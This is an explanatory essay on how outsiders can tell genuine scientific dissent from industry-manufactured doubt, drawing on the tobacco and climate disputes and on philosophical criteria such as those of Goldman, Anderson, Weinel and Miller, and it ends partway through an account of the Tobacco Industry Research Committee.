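# Telling genuine expert dissent from manufactured doubt in disputes over tobacco, climate and AI risk

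## What is manufactured doubt, and how does it differ from honest disagreement?

Scientists often disagree about a danger in front of people who cannot check the science. One professor testifies that a product causes cancer, and another with similar credentials testifies that nobody has shown this. Legislators, jurors and newspaper readers still have to decide what to believe. The second professor may be offering genuine dissent, a minority view that a scientist holds for scientific reasons and would revise if the evidence went against it. Or the testimony may be part of a campaign of manufactured doubt, in which an interested party produces or spreads doubt about a finding to delay action, whatever the state of the evidence. The standard example is the cigarette makers' long campaign against the finding that smoking causes lung cancer, and the campaign against climate science closely resembled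 it. Some people now have a similar suspicion about the expert dispute over AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe.

People can rarely work through the science themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this approach extremely unpromising, because training gives experts a large head start. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* adds that people tend to overrate their grasp of how things work, so they are poor judges of when they understand enough to take a side. Journalists, who choose which experts the public hears, are not much better off. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) describes journalists as dependent on people whose knowledge they cannot fully follow.

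Disagreement alone does not show that anything is wrong. *Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) identifies ten types of disagreement, based on a literature study and expert interviews. Some come from the expert's competence, interests or worldview. Others come from the uncertainty of research on a complex world or from the information itself, as when one expert relies on a single case and another on many pooled studies. Two equally skilled experts with no stake in the answer can weigh the same evidence differently and both be reasonable. A few conflicts exist only for the listener. For example, coffee might both harm the heart and prevent type 2 diabetes, so someone who reads both claims still does not know whether to drink it.

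### Three separate questions

People arguing about dissenters often confuse three questions: whether the dissenter believes what he says, whether somebody pays him, and whether he is right. Here, "contrarian" means someone who publicly rejects a well-supported finding, regardless of whether he believes what he says or is paid. Every combination of answers is possible, as these invented cases show.

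| Sincere? | Paid? | Right? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A solvent maker's toxicologist believes the solvent is harmless, and thirty years of health records bear her out. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A chemist with a grant from a paint company believes the paint is safe, and it poisons children. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A retired engineer warns a town at his own expense that its dam will fail, and it fails. |
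| Yes | No | No | A surgeon spends her savings trying to prove that a vaccine causes deafness, which it does not. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A consultant privately fears a food dye, swears for a fee that it is safe, and turns out to have told the truth by accident. |
| No | Yes | No | A consultant reads his client's own data on harm and tells a parliament that the question is open. |
| No | No | Yes | A physicist attacks a rival's theory out of spite while thinking it sound, and the theory collapses. |
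| No | No | No | A lecturer denies a finding he accepts because his political friends applaud him for it. |

Sincerity is the main difference between genuine dissent and its imitation, but it is the only item on the list that nobody can observe. Genuine dissent also requires that some result could change the dissenter's mind. The surgeon in the table is sincere, but she does not meet the definition if no result could change hers. Outsiders may find traces of payment, but whether a dissenter is correct usually becomes clear only after the time for a decision has passed. Outsiders therefore rely on markers, which are observable features, such as funding or publication record, from which they try to infer the rest.

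Genuine dissent is a view that a scientist holds, while manufactured doubt is something an interested party does, so one article can involve both. For example, an honest sceptic might write an article disputing a finding, and a company that dislikes the finding might send a copy to every member of parliament. The company has corrupted nobody and has only picked what suits it from the range of honest opinion.

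### The tobacco and climate disputes in outline

The evidence against smoking became hard to ignore in 1950, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, reported that lung cancer patients were more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. In December 1953 the heads of the large American cigarette companies met in New York to plan a response. The following month they published a newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", questioning the findings and promising more research. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The companies disputed the link for decades more, and one company's internal memo from 1969 included the phrase "doubt is our product". In 1998 the largest firms settled with 46 states, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the industry had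 deceived the public.

In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that the warming had begun, and the United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the research. A year later oil, coal, car and other companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which stressed scientific uncertainty and fought limits on emissions until it disbanded in 2002. The IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" on climate in 1995, and in 1997 governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission targets. From 1998 the Oregon petition's organisers collected signatures from people with science degrees who rejected the case for such limits. In 2021 the IPCC called human influence on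 the warming unequivocal.

Any judgement of the dissenters depends on when they spoke. A careful scientist could still doubt the link between smoking and cancer in 1953, but would have needed much better reasons to do so in 1970. The tobacco companies' purpose was much the same in both years. The definition of manufactured doubt includes the phrase "whatever the state of the evidence" because a campaign can begin while the question is still open.

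An outsider can mistake manufactured doubt for genuine dissent, or the reverse. The first mistake helps postpone action on a real danger. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* reports that people who believe scientists disagree about the causes and severity of climate change are less willing to support measures against it. A campaign can therefore succeed by persuading people that the experts are split, without persuading anyone that the finding is false.

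Mistaking genuine dissent for manufactured doubt does a different kind of harm. If the minority is right, people go on acting on the majority's error for longer. Even a mistaken minority can force the majority to state and test its reasons, and Deroover and colleagues write that progress depends on a plurality of scientific perspectives. This second error is also harder to notice. Delay over a real hazard eventually produces patients or floods that people can count, but a scientist who drops a sound objection for fear of being called a shill leaves no record of it. Which mistake is worse depends on the case, since a needless warning label on a sweetener does far less harm than twenty extra years of unrestricted cigarette advertising.

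### What an outsider can go by

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its usual modern form. His novice faces two putative experts who contradict each other and has no opinion of his own on the subject that he would trust. Goldman listed five possible sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
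3. appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including the credentials they have earned;
4. evidence of their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Most of the steps in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every point and the other never manages an answer, that is some evidence of who knows more. Speed and polish look similar but are much weaker evidence, since coached witnesses and practised debaters have plenty of both.

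Counting heads has a subtler fault, which Goldman shows with a little probability theory. Let H be the disputed claim and let X and Y be two experts who both endorse it. The weight of their joint support is a ratio, namely how probable that support would be if H were true, divided by how probable it would be if H were false. The ratio splits into two factors:

[P(X endorses H, if H is true) ÷ P(X endorses H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

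Suppose X endorses true claims of this kind 80 per cent of the time and false ones 20 per cent of the time. The first factor is 80 divided by 20, or 4, and a novice who began at even odds should become 80 per cent confident. If Y is just as reliable and has examined the matter independently, the second factor is also 4, the product is 16, and confidence rises to about 94 per cent. But if Y follows X nine times out of ten whether X is right or wrong, the second factor is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1. Y's support adds nothing, and nor would that of a thousand more like Y. A long petition may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among a few laboratories that have checked one another's work. The same arithmetic applies to a majority whose members have all taken their view from the same few leaders.

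Third-party appraisals have a related weakness, because on Goldman's account a degree largely certifies that the holder has mastered the methods and beliefs that established experts consider basic. Evidence of experts' interests is often easier to get, and if only one of two experts has a reason to lie, common sense favours the other. Goldman adds that interests can also bias sincere opinions, so proof that an expert was paid does not show that the expert is lying. He worries more about biases shared by a whole field. Researchers who compete for money and recognition may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, and a novice who asks others in the field for a second opinion will hear the same overstatement.

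Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out now whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who is repeatedly right about such claims evidently knows the subject. But novices seldom have such records, and Goldman describes his conclusion as "decidedly mixed".

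Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, was more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), she claimed that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could easily apply her criteria, and she used global warming to demonstrate it. Cormick and Edelsztein describe the criteria in detail in *Scratching where it doesn’t itch*. The first is expertise, which Anderson ranks in eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists trained in other fields, to active researchers and then leaders in the relevant field. The second is honesty, and conflicts of interest, plagiarism and selective use of evidence count against it. The third is epistemic responsibility, which means submitting to peer review and answering objections. In her example of a failure, which a listener can notice without knowing any biology, someone says that no transitional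 fossils exist, hears a palaeontologist list the ancestors of the whale one by one, and simply repeats the claim.

The last criterion is consensus among the people who pass the other three. Surveys of experts, reviews of the literature and statements by scientific academies should reveal it. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus, and then to accept it despite a handful of dissenters. That is reasonable advice for a reader, but it is less help to a government that must decide whether to regulate while the experts are still divided, as they are over AI risk.

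Anderson's critics doubt that her criteria are so easy to use. Cormick and Edelsztein report Neil Levy's objection that the credentials on the ladder are "polluted", because universities also chase funding and manage their image, and peer reviewers have interests of their own. Jeffrey Friedman objects that the ladder gives power to whichever group has captured its upper rungs. Cormick and Edelsztein answer that credentials may still be necessary even if they are not sufficient, and that a group which captures a discipline in one place will face critics elsewhere. Their own complaint is that Anderson's method doesn't work against every kind of denial. It works well against what the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway called the "tobacco strategy", in which deniers accept that a scientific consensus would count as proof and therefore insist that none exists. A listener can look the consensus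 up. But the method doesn't help with people who accept that the experts agree and see this as evidence of a plot, as flat-Earthers and many opponents of vaccines do.

### How people explain expert disagreement

Surveys and experiments give some idea of how people judge scientific disputes without a list of criteria. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, asked 605 American adults to read about a real dispute, over dark matter, marijuana or sea level rise, and rate 30 possible causes of scientific disagreement. A factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to rate alike, found three clusters: incompetence and differences in research method, personal gain and values, and the complexity and uncertainty of the subject.

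So people did distinguish incompetence from self-interest. They drew no clear line between a careless scientist and one who uses a different method, or between a scientist who stands to gain and one with strong convictions. The second confusion matters more for spotting manufactured doubt, because it treats whether scientists are paid and whether they are sincere as the same question. People were rating these causes in general, though, and might still separate them if they had the facts about a particular scientist. The sample is another reason for caution, since it came from an opt-in online panel and was older and better educated than the country as a whole.

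Studies differ on who prefers which explanation of expert disagreement. In earlier American research that Dieckmann and Johnson review, less educated respondents tended to blame incompetence, while more educated ones pointed to complexity and bias. When Finns were asked about food additives, the educated favoured self-interest as an explanation, and the less educated favoured the general difficulty of getting scientific knowledge. In a German study, participants suspected motives more when one disputant worked in industry and the other at a university. In their own two studies, Dieckmann and Johnson found that attitudes and worldviews predicted people's explanations better than knowledge or skill did. This is a problem for any method that relies on listeners to apply criteria evenly to both sides.

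van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, tested the reaction to dissenters directly. In three Australian experiments, each with a little over 100 participants, people read short news items in which a scientist made a claim and a second person called it debatable. The researchers varied whether the second person worked in the relevant field and whether he or she had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. In all three samples readers trusted the original scientist more when the critic came from the wrong field. The vested interest made little difference outside the student sample. Even for the students the paper is inconsistent: its abstract reports an effect on belief in the claim but none on trust in the scientist, while its results section gives a small effect on trust, 6.32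 against 6.05 on a scale from 0 to 10.

If that holds more widely, readers make little use of one of the easiest pieces of evidence for an outsider to get. But the items dealt with neutral subjects, such as how high black swifts fly on moonlit nights, and mentioned the critic's interest only in a few words after the name, so some readers may have missed it or seen no reason to care.

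## Can a checklist separate genuine from counterfeit controversies?

Goldman and Anderson wanted to help laypeople decide which experts to believe. It is easier to find out whether the experts are still arguing, and Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, proposes a way for policymakers to do this. He calls a public scientific dispute a counterfeit controversy if it matches no ongoing argument among the relevant experts, and he thinks policymakers should ignore such disputes. His method doesn't show which side is right when the experts really are divided. He also doesn't say that a dissenter in a counterfeit controversy must be wrong, since later research might support the claim.

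### Kiwi fruit and AZT

Weinel imagines waking up one morning convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer, perhaps because people inhale fibres from the skin. He sends out a press release and the newspapers print it. Heavy kiwi eaters with lung cancer come forward, and pressure groups demand a ban. Cancer researchers object, but the row continues. Weinel thinks a government should neither ban kiwi imports nor appoint a commission, because otherwise anyone could start a controversy and the state would have to investigate an endless supply of imaginary risks. He draws four criteria from the example:

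1. **Conceptual continuity with science.** The people making the claim must intend it to fit existing science as far as possible. They may propose something revolutionary, but they can't rely on magic or divination.
2. **Expertise of the originator.** Whoever started the dispute must know the subject, usually from working among specialists. Long practice also counts, so a kiwi packer who had seen many colleagues die of lung cancer would be a more credible originator than Weinel.
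3. **Constitutive work.** Somebody must have done the experiments, theoretical work or systematic observation that scientists treat as a contribution to knowledge. This usually means a peer-reviewed paper, though careful records kept by an amateur can qualify.
4. **Explicit argument.** The relevant experts must still be arguing about the claim. If they have examined it and moved on, or never took it seriously, there is no scientific controversy.

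A dispute that fails any one of these is counterfeit. The kiwi scare fails all four.

Weinel's most detailed real case comes from South Africa. In 1994 a clinical trial showed that the drug AZT roughly halved the risk that a mother with HIV would pass the virus to her baby, and later trials confirmed that it worked. The South African government was about to open pilot sites in every province when it shelved the plan in late 1998, arguing that the money would do more good in education and prevention. A year later President Thabo Mbeki gave a different reason, telling the second chamber of parliament that a large scientific literature described AZT as dangerously toxic and urging members to read it on the internet. The dispute lasted until 2003, when the courts forced the government to provide the drug.

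Weinel classes the dispute as counterfeit because Mbeki lacked the expertise to start it. Mbeki had no training in pharmacology or any related field. His interest began with a manuscript by a lawyer, Anthony Brink, who had collected passages about AZT's risks and left out its benefits. Mbeki also appears to have visited websites run by people who denied that HIV causes AIDS. He consulted a few scientists briefly and stayed in touch only with those who agreed that the drug was too toxic. Weinel argues that someone who reads papers in isolation cannot know which ones specialists take seriously. Weinel searched hard for peer-reviewed papers concluding that AZT's risks outweighed its benefits and found one, published the month after Mbeki's speech.

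The government estimated that about 70,000 babies a year caught HIV from their mothers. Weinel halves that number and multiplies it by the three years of delay, which gives 105,000 infections that a national programme could have prevented. This is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, because it assumes that every mother who needed the drug would have received it from the first day.

His verdict on the dispute seems right, but Mbeki's lack of expertise is an odd reason for it. Mbeki was repeating other people's claims, and a president who repeated a toxicologist's sound warning would have had no more training than Mbeki did. The best-known scientist who denied that HIV causes AIDS was Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist. If Duesberg counts as the originator, the expertise criterion no longer clearly settles the case. The dispute is still counterfeit, but only because AIDS researchers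 had rejected the deniers' arguments years earlier and stopped discussing them.

### What the other criteria require an outsider to know

The criterion of constitutive work is easier to apply. In 1998 the British gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. The parents of eight of the children said that behavioural changes had begun soon after the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The researchers wrote that they had not proved an association with the vaccine, but at a press conference and in a video for journalists, Wakefield raised doubts about its safety and suggested giving three separate vaccines instead. Weinel accepts that Wakefield probably had enough expertise to speak on the subject, but finds that his research did not support what he told the press. A reporter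 could have discovered this the same day by reading the paper, which the journal retracted twelve years later.

Explicit argument is much harder to check. In the early 1990s American physicists wanted hundreds of millions of dollars for LIGO, a detector that would use lasers to look for gravitational waves. Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, told members of Congress that the much cheaper metal bars he had invented in the 1960s were just as sensitive. He could cite new calculations he had published in 1984 and a 1989 paper reporting signals from a supernova, while his opponents could cite a 1992 refutation. To a congressional aide this must have looked like two groups of physicists arguing in the journals.

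According to Weinel, though, the real argument had ended in the 1980s. Physicists had rejected Weber's claims at conferences and hadn't bothered to do so in print, because nothing depended on the claims until he began lobbying. The 1992 refutation mainly gave LIGO's supporters something to show Congress. Weinel knows this from the sociologist Harry Collins, who had studied the field closely, and few outsiders can consult someone like him. Accepting an unwritten argument as proof that experts have settled a question also carries some risk, since any majority that wanted to avoid answering a critic could claim that such an argument had taken place.

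Weinel admits that he chose extreme cases and analysed them after they were over. The tobacco industry could also have passed most of his tests, which is a bigger problem for spotting manufactured doubt. It could fund qualified scientists to do real experiments within ordinary medical science, which would satisfy the first three criteria. The fourth is explicit argument, and experts were still arguing about smoking when the companies began their campaign. An official who applied the criteria in January 1954 would have had to conclude, correctly, that the dispute was genuine.

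### Who pays for a mistake

Weinel deliberately leaves out motives and interests. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner make interests central to their account through inductive risk, the harm that follows from wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific claim.

Inductive risk matters because two honest people who agree on the probability of harm can reach opposite decisions if they disagree about how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose the probability that a solvent is harmful is p. Banning it when it is harmless would cause a loss of 1 unit, and leaving it on sale when it is harmful would cause a loss of 9. The expected loss is (1 − p) × 1 from a ban and p × 9 from doing nothing, so a ban has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than 1/10. If the two losses were swapped, p would have to be greater than 9/10. At a probability of one half, someone who accepted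 the first set of losses would therefore ban the solvent, and someone who accepted the second would not. But the manufacturer bears most of the loss from a needless ban, while its customers bear most of the loss if a harmful solvent stays on sale. A manufacturer that bore none of the customers' loss and counted only its own would oppose a ban at any probability short of certainty.

In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (2015), Biddle and Leuschner list four conditions under which dissent from a hypothesis H impedes research instead of helping it. Smoking is a standard test case, and Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, a reply from 2021, thinks the dissent over it meets all four:

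1. "The nonepistemic consequences of wrongly rejecting H are likely to be severe." "Nonepistemic" here means practical. If H is the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, people who wrongly reject it go on smoking, and many of them die.
2. "The dissenting research that constitutes the objection violates established conventional standards." Miller judges that the research behind the tobacco dissent relied on dubious scientific standards.
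3. The dissenters' research shows "intolerance for producer risks at the expense of public risks". The producer risk was that cigarette makers would lose sales over a false alarm. The dissenting research protected them from that risk and left smokers exposed to disease.
4. "Producer risks and public risks fall largely upon different parties." The companies stood to lose money, while smokers and the people around them stood to lose their health.

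Biddle and Leuschner call their four conditions jointly sufficient, so dissent that meets all four is harmful to research, but dissent that meets only three may be harmful too. Weinel's rule is much harsher, because a controversy that fails even one of his criteria is counterfeit. An official who uses Weinel's list is therefore more likely to dismiss a dispute that deserves attention, while one who uses Biddle and Leuschner's is more likely to accept a harmful dispute as genuine.

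Their conditions also leave open whether the dissenter is sincere. A scientist who honestly worries about needless regulation, and does sloppy work because of that worry, could meet all four. Leaving sincerity out makes sense given what they want to prevent, which includes campaigns so aggressive that researchers drop a subject or state their findings more weakly than they think the evidence warrants. But showing that a case meets all four conditions does not show that anyone manufactured the doubt.

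### Three objections

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that none of the usual criteria work for identifying normatively inappropriate dissent, meaning dissent that yields none of the benefits that even mistaken dissent usually brings to research. A useful criterion has to catch such dissent early enough to prevent harm, without also catching legitimate dissent.

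One objection is that the conditions about producers don't fit some of the clearest cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who call childhood vaccines dangerous, threaten the profits of drug companies. Even climate denial hurts some producers, such as makers of solar panels. Miller notes that this does not strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who never said that all harmful dissent must meet their conditions. But a health minister would have little use for a checklist that leaves out HIV denial and opposition to vaccines.

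The condition about conventional standards has a different problem. The two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard. One group sees a signal where the other sees noise, or they give different weight to virtues that both accept. Elliott reports in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* that Soazig Le Bihan and Iheanyi Amadi think only this condition, of the four, makes dissent harmful in a wide range of circumstances. If they are right, the account depends most on the condition that is hardest for an outsider to judge.

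Many people find it natural to require that dissenters respond to criticism, but this rule runs into the same difficulty. The philosopher Helen Longino made responsiveness one of the norms of a healthy scientific community, and on her account dissent becomes inappropriate when dissenters carry on without answering criticism. Anderson's example of the man who keeps repeating that no transitional fossils exist is an easy case. Most cases are harder, because the dissenters do reply and the majority considers the replies inadequate. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, conclude that neither responding to criticism nor sharing standards works as a test. Such norms exclude valuable research if read strictly and let through much of the climate denial they were supposed to catch if read loosely. *Taking responsibility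 for health in an epistemically polluted environment* adds that the test can be circular, since opponents of vaccines deny that anyone has refuted them and say that mainstream scientists are refusing to admit defeat.

The remaining possible test is bad faith, which is what most people mean by manufactured dissent. *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them* (de Melo-Martín, 2023) gives several reasons why this test cannot work. People with bad motives try to hide them. A single study may involve dozens of researchers with different intentions, and a company with its own intentions may then circulate the results. The tobacco case has plenty of evidence of bad faith, but it became public long after the campaign had done most of its damage.

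Observers sometimes look for indirect signs of bad faith, such as a financial interest, a preference for addressing the public over other scientists, or a habit of finding fault without offering an alternative. De Melo-Martín finds innocent explanations for all of them. Patients whom researchers ignore may have to go to the press, and a critic can show that a study is flawed without having a better theory. Studies also tend to reach conclusions that suit whoever paid for them. This funding effect is a good reason to check industry research more closely, but, as Goldman noted, it doesn't prove insincerity.

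Bad motives do not always produce bad research. In the 1960s and 1970s the American sugar industry sponsored work that blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease and drew attention away from sugar. De Melo-Martín thinks the findings about fat were arguably sound, though historians dispute how much the sponsorship mattered. An outsider who could prove the sponsor's motive would still not know whether to believe the study.

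She also points out that an industry can manufacture agreement as well as doubt. In 1996 the American Pain Society proposed that doctors treat pain as a "fifth vital sign", and the campaign's supporters included Veterans Affairs and the body that accredits American hospitals. Meanwhile drug makers paid for publications and talks that played down the risk of opioid addiction, and they influenced the guidelines that doctors followed. Doctors who objected were dissenting from a misleading consensus. None of the checklists so far would have made an outsider suspicious of the majority, because they all examine only the dissenters.

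How reliable a test must be depends on what people do with the result. De Melo-Martín thinks an unreliable test does little harm if people only use it to choose which studies to check more carefully, since scientists are supposed to check everything anyway. But its mistakes can silence people who are right if it is used to decide whom to ignore or whose funding to stop. The risk is greatest for researchers who challenge a field's usual methods, because they look the most like cranks.

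### Miller's reply

Miller accepts much of this criticism but thinks the idea behind Biddle and Leuschner's account can survive it. He drops the reference to producers and proposes three conditions, counting dissent as inappropriate if it violates any one of them.

- **Political legitimacy.** The process that produced the dissenting view, and that turned it into a basis for public action, must be politically legitimate. Miller suggests that this might rule out massive lobbying and require the people affected to have a say.
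- **Fairness.** The risks of wrongly accepting the dissenting view must fall fairly on different groups in society.
- **Workable evidential thresholds.** Dissenters must set a standard of proof that allows meaningful findings, and must not knowingly choose one that is likely to rule out certain results in advance.

The fairness condition covers HIV denial and opposition to vaccines, because it applies whether a producer gains or loses. The condition on thresholds allows honest scientists to disagree about standards, but only within limits. By convention, many scientists call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. Miller thinks they could equally well have settled on 4.6 or 6 per cent, and that a regulator worried about a poison might reasonably accept 7. A threshold of 45 per cent would be useless, because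 it would let through results barely distinguishable from chance.

His example of a standard chosen to avoid a result is a pair of experiments on ladybirds. In 2001 an industry researcher fed them maize that carried a gene for a toxin against rootworm, and almost all those that ate it were dead by the eighth day. In a later experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the maize was safe for ladybirds. Everything in the second report could have been true, and a reader who didn't know about the first experiment would have had no reason to object to a seven-day study.

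Political legitimacy is the weakest of the three tests. Miller leaves it to political philosophers and ordinary politics to decide which processes are legitimate, and campaigners with a sound case lobby too. The fairness test is flawed because a view can spread risks unfairly and still be true. Miller replies that value judgements shape which claims scientists accept, so bad judgements make the claims defective. This reply works for a study designed to protect a manufacturer, but less well for a company that profits from doubt about a hazard that turns out not to exist.

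Miller himself sees a further difficulty. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS often say that HIV drugs cause it. On that view, treatment puts an unfair risk on patients, while doctors think that withholding treatment does. So nobody can apply the fairness condition without first deciding who is right about the drugs.

Miller's solution is to ask what best explains the consensus. Experts might agree because agreement serves some other purpose, because they happened to guess correctly, or because somebody has misled them. If none of these explains the agreement well, the best remaining explanation is that they know what they are talking about. He looks for three signs of this:

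- they use the same terms with the same meanings and share basic assumptions;
- their evidence seems to come from several different methods;
- they are a varied group, including people from public and private institutions and with different politics.

The last two fit well with Goldman's arithmetic, since people with different methods and loyalties are less likely to be copying one another. Miller then asks the same question about the dissenters. He thinks Duesberg's personal investment in his theory and political support from outside science together explain HIV denial better than knowledge does.

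This method can help an outsider while a dispute is going on, but it is not foolproof. Medical societies, a government department and an accrediting body supported the campaign to treat pain more aggressively, so its backers would have looked fairly diverse in the late 1990s. Only someone who knew about the drug companies' role would have seen that their money connected parts of the campaign. The method also helps little where there is no consensus to explain, as with AI risk.

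### Hard cases as disputes over values

Martini and Andreoletti (2021), in *Genuine versus bogus scientific controversies*, offer six epistemic criteria based on research about expertise. They describe the method as a heuristic that works directly on scientific reports and relies mostly on the social structure of science. They test it on the dispute over statins, the widely prescribed cholesterol-lowering drugs. Scientific reports are available while a dispute is going on, unlike proof of anyone's motives. But a single case can't show how often the criteria would mislead in other disputes.

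Elliott's 2024 paper in *Synthese* starts from the cases that checklists leave unresolved. One is the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical that may disrupt hormones. Some critics think the chemical industry influences the scientists who play down its dangers, and they compare the dispute to tobacco, while others say those scientists have reasonable arguments. Both groups could read Miller's conditions and still disagree about whether the dissent violates them.

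Elliott suggests treating many such cases as disputes over value judgements, by which he means choices that require weighing desirable features instead of following a fixed rule. His main example is Lyme disease, a tick-borne bacterial infection. Medical guidelines recommend a short course of antibiotics, but some patients and doctors believe that the infection can persist and that months of treatment sometimes help. Randomised trials have generally found no benefit from longer treatment, which can have serious side effects. Leading specialists have called the dissenting view "antiscientific, baseless and unethical".

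But Elliott finds that the dispute involves real choices as well as insults. Some trials did find less fatigue for a time, and someone has to decide how much that improvement matters. Some of the patients had already taken a lot of antibiotics, which may have made them less likely to benefit. Doctors also disagree about how much weight to give the many reports of dramatic individual recoveries compared with trials. A scientist could reasonably think the treatment deserves more research and still advise against prescribing it.

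Weinel tried to keep questions like these separate from the science. He would not have objected if Mbeki had said he disliked depending on foreign drug companies or preferred to spend the money elsewhere, because those are political choices. The Lyme case suggests that the two are harder to separate, since people also make value judgements when they decide what the evidence shows. Separating disputed facts from disputed priorities still helps policymakers see which disagreements more data might settle.

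However, Elliott's approach is easy to exploit when it is used to detect manufactured doubt. A company that wants delay can always say that it merely has a higher standard of proof than its critics. Elliott partly allows for this, since he would still use Biddle and Leuschner's or Miller's criteria to reject the most flagrant cases. He also suggests that dissenters state their value judgements openly. An outsider could then check whether a company applies the same high standard to studies that support its product's safety.

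### Which tests work while the dispute is live

The tests differ a good deal in what an outsider needs to know before applying them.

| Test | What an outsider would need | Usable during the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual continuity | The claim itself | Yes, but it excludes only the wildest claims |
| Expertise of the originator | The person's training, work and contacts | Usually, though people may disagree about who the originator is |
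| Constitutive work | The dissenter's own research | Yes, especially if the public claim goes further than the research |
| Explicit argument | Recent independent reviews, or a well-informed insider | Often in large fields, less often in small ones |
| Response to criticism | The exchanges between the two sides | Partly: silence is easy to see, but a poor answer is not |
| Workable thresholds | The study's plan and any earlier results | Only if the researchers have made these public |
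| Fairness | Who would suffer from each possible mistake | Yes, unless the sides disagree about which mistake does the harm |
| Explanation of the consensus | Who agrees, on what evidence, and who pays them | Partly, if a consensus exists |
| Good faith | Private letters and memos | Rarely |

Continuity, expertise and constitutive work are the easiest criteria to check, and they would have been enough to deal with the kiwi scare. They are much less useful against a rich company, because it can hire people with the right qualifications and pay for real research. An outsider then has to find out whether the experts are still arguing, and the best place to look is a recent review by people who don't depend on either side for money. In 1965 an official could have taken the previous year's Surgeon General's report and asked the cigarette companies which of its findings they could answer. An official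 in 1955 had no such report, and the companies' internal papers were not yet public.

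## How was paid doubt about tobacco and climate exposed?

On 4 January 1954, the tobacco industry's "Frank Statement" ran in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. It had 14 sponsors, all tobacco companies or trade associations, according to *TIRC Announced*, which reprints the text. The sponsors wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and that they believed their products did not injure health. They also promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" with advice from scientists who had no interest in the industry.

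Readers of the advertisement could see that its sponsors sold cigarettes, but not that the research committee had been part of a publicity plan from the start. At the New York meeting three weeks earlier, the heads of all but one of the big companies had turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. PBS's *A Council of War* quotes a memo of 24 December that described "a serious problem of public relations". According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's founder, John Hill, convinced the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

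That is evidence of a motive, but not evidence that anyone at the meeting thought cigarettes caused cancer. Some people in the industry already had reason to think so. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the research for the company and wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. That November, a panel advising the British Ministry of Health called the association real and probably causal, in a report the ministry did not publish. The executives may still have considered the question open then, but that became much harder to believe after 1958, when three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured North America and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer.

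### The research council and its lawyers

The committee, which took the name Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, gave grants to real university scientists. Its advisers also spoke to the press. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* describes one of them, whom newspapers called a "famous lung cancer specialist", telling the *Washington Post* in late 1954 that he did not think smoking had anything to do with the disease. He may well have meant it, but readers could not know whether he did or how the companies themselves rated the research.

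Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* quotes Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, writing privately in 1963 that most of the research was "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory". An honest biologist could therefore take a grant for sound basic work, and the companies could still tell the public that they were investigating. In *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012), the historian Allan Brandt argues that the campaign depended on creating such conflicts between industry and universities.

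The council also paid for "special projects", which its board of scientists did not choose. According to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2003), lawyers recommended these projects, the companies approved them, and lawyers then administered the work. The filing was the government's side of a lawsuit, but the judge later agreed that the lawyers had been central. A lawyer preparing to defend a cigarette company wants findings and witnesses that will help in court, whether or not they help anyone understand cancer. Using lawyers may also have kept some documents secret for longer, because courts protect many communications between lawyers and their clients.

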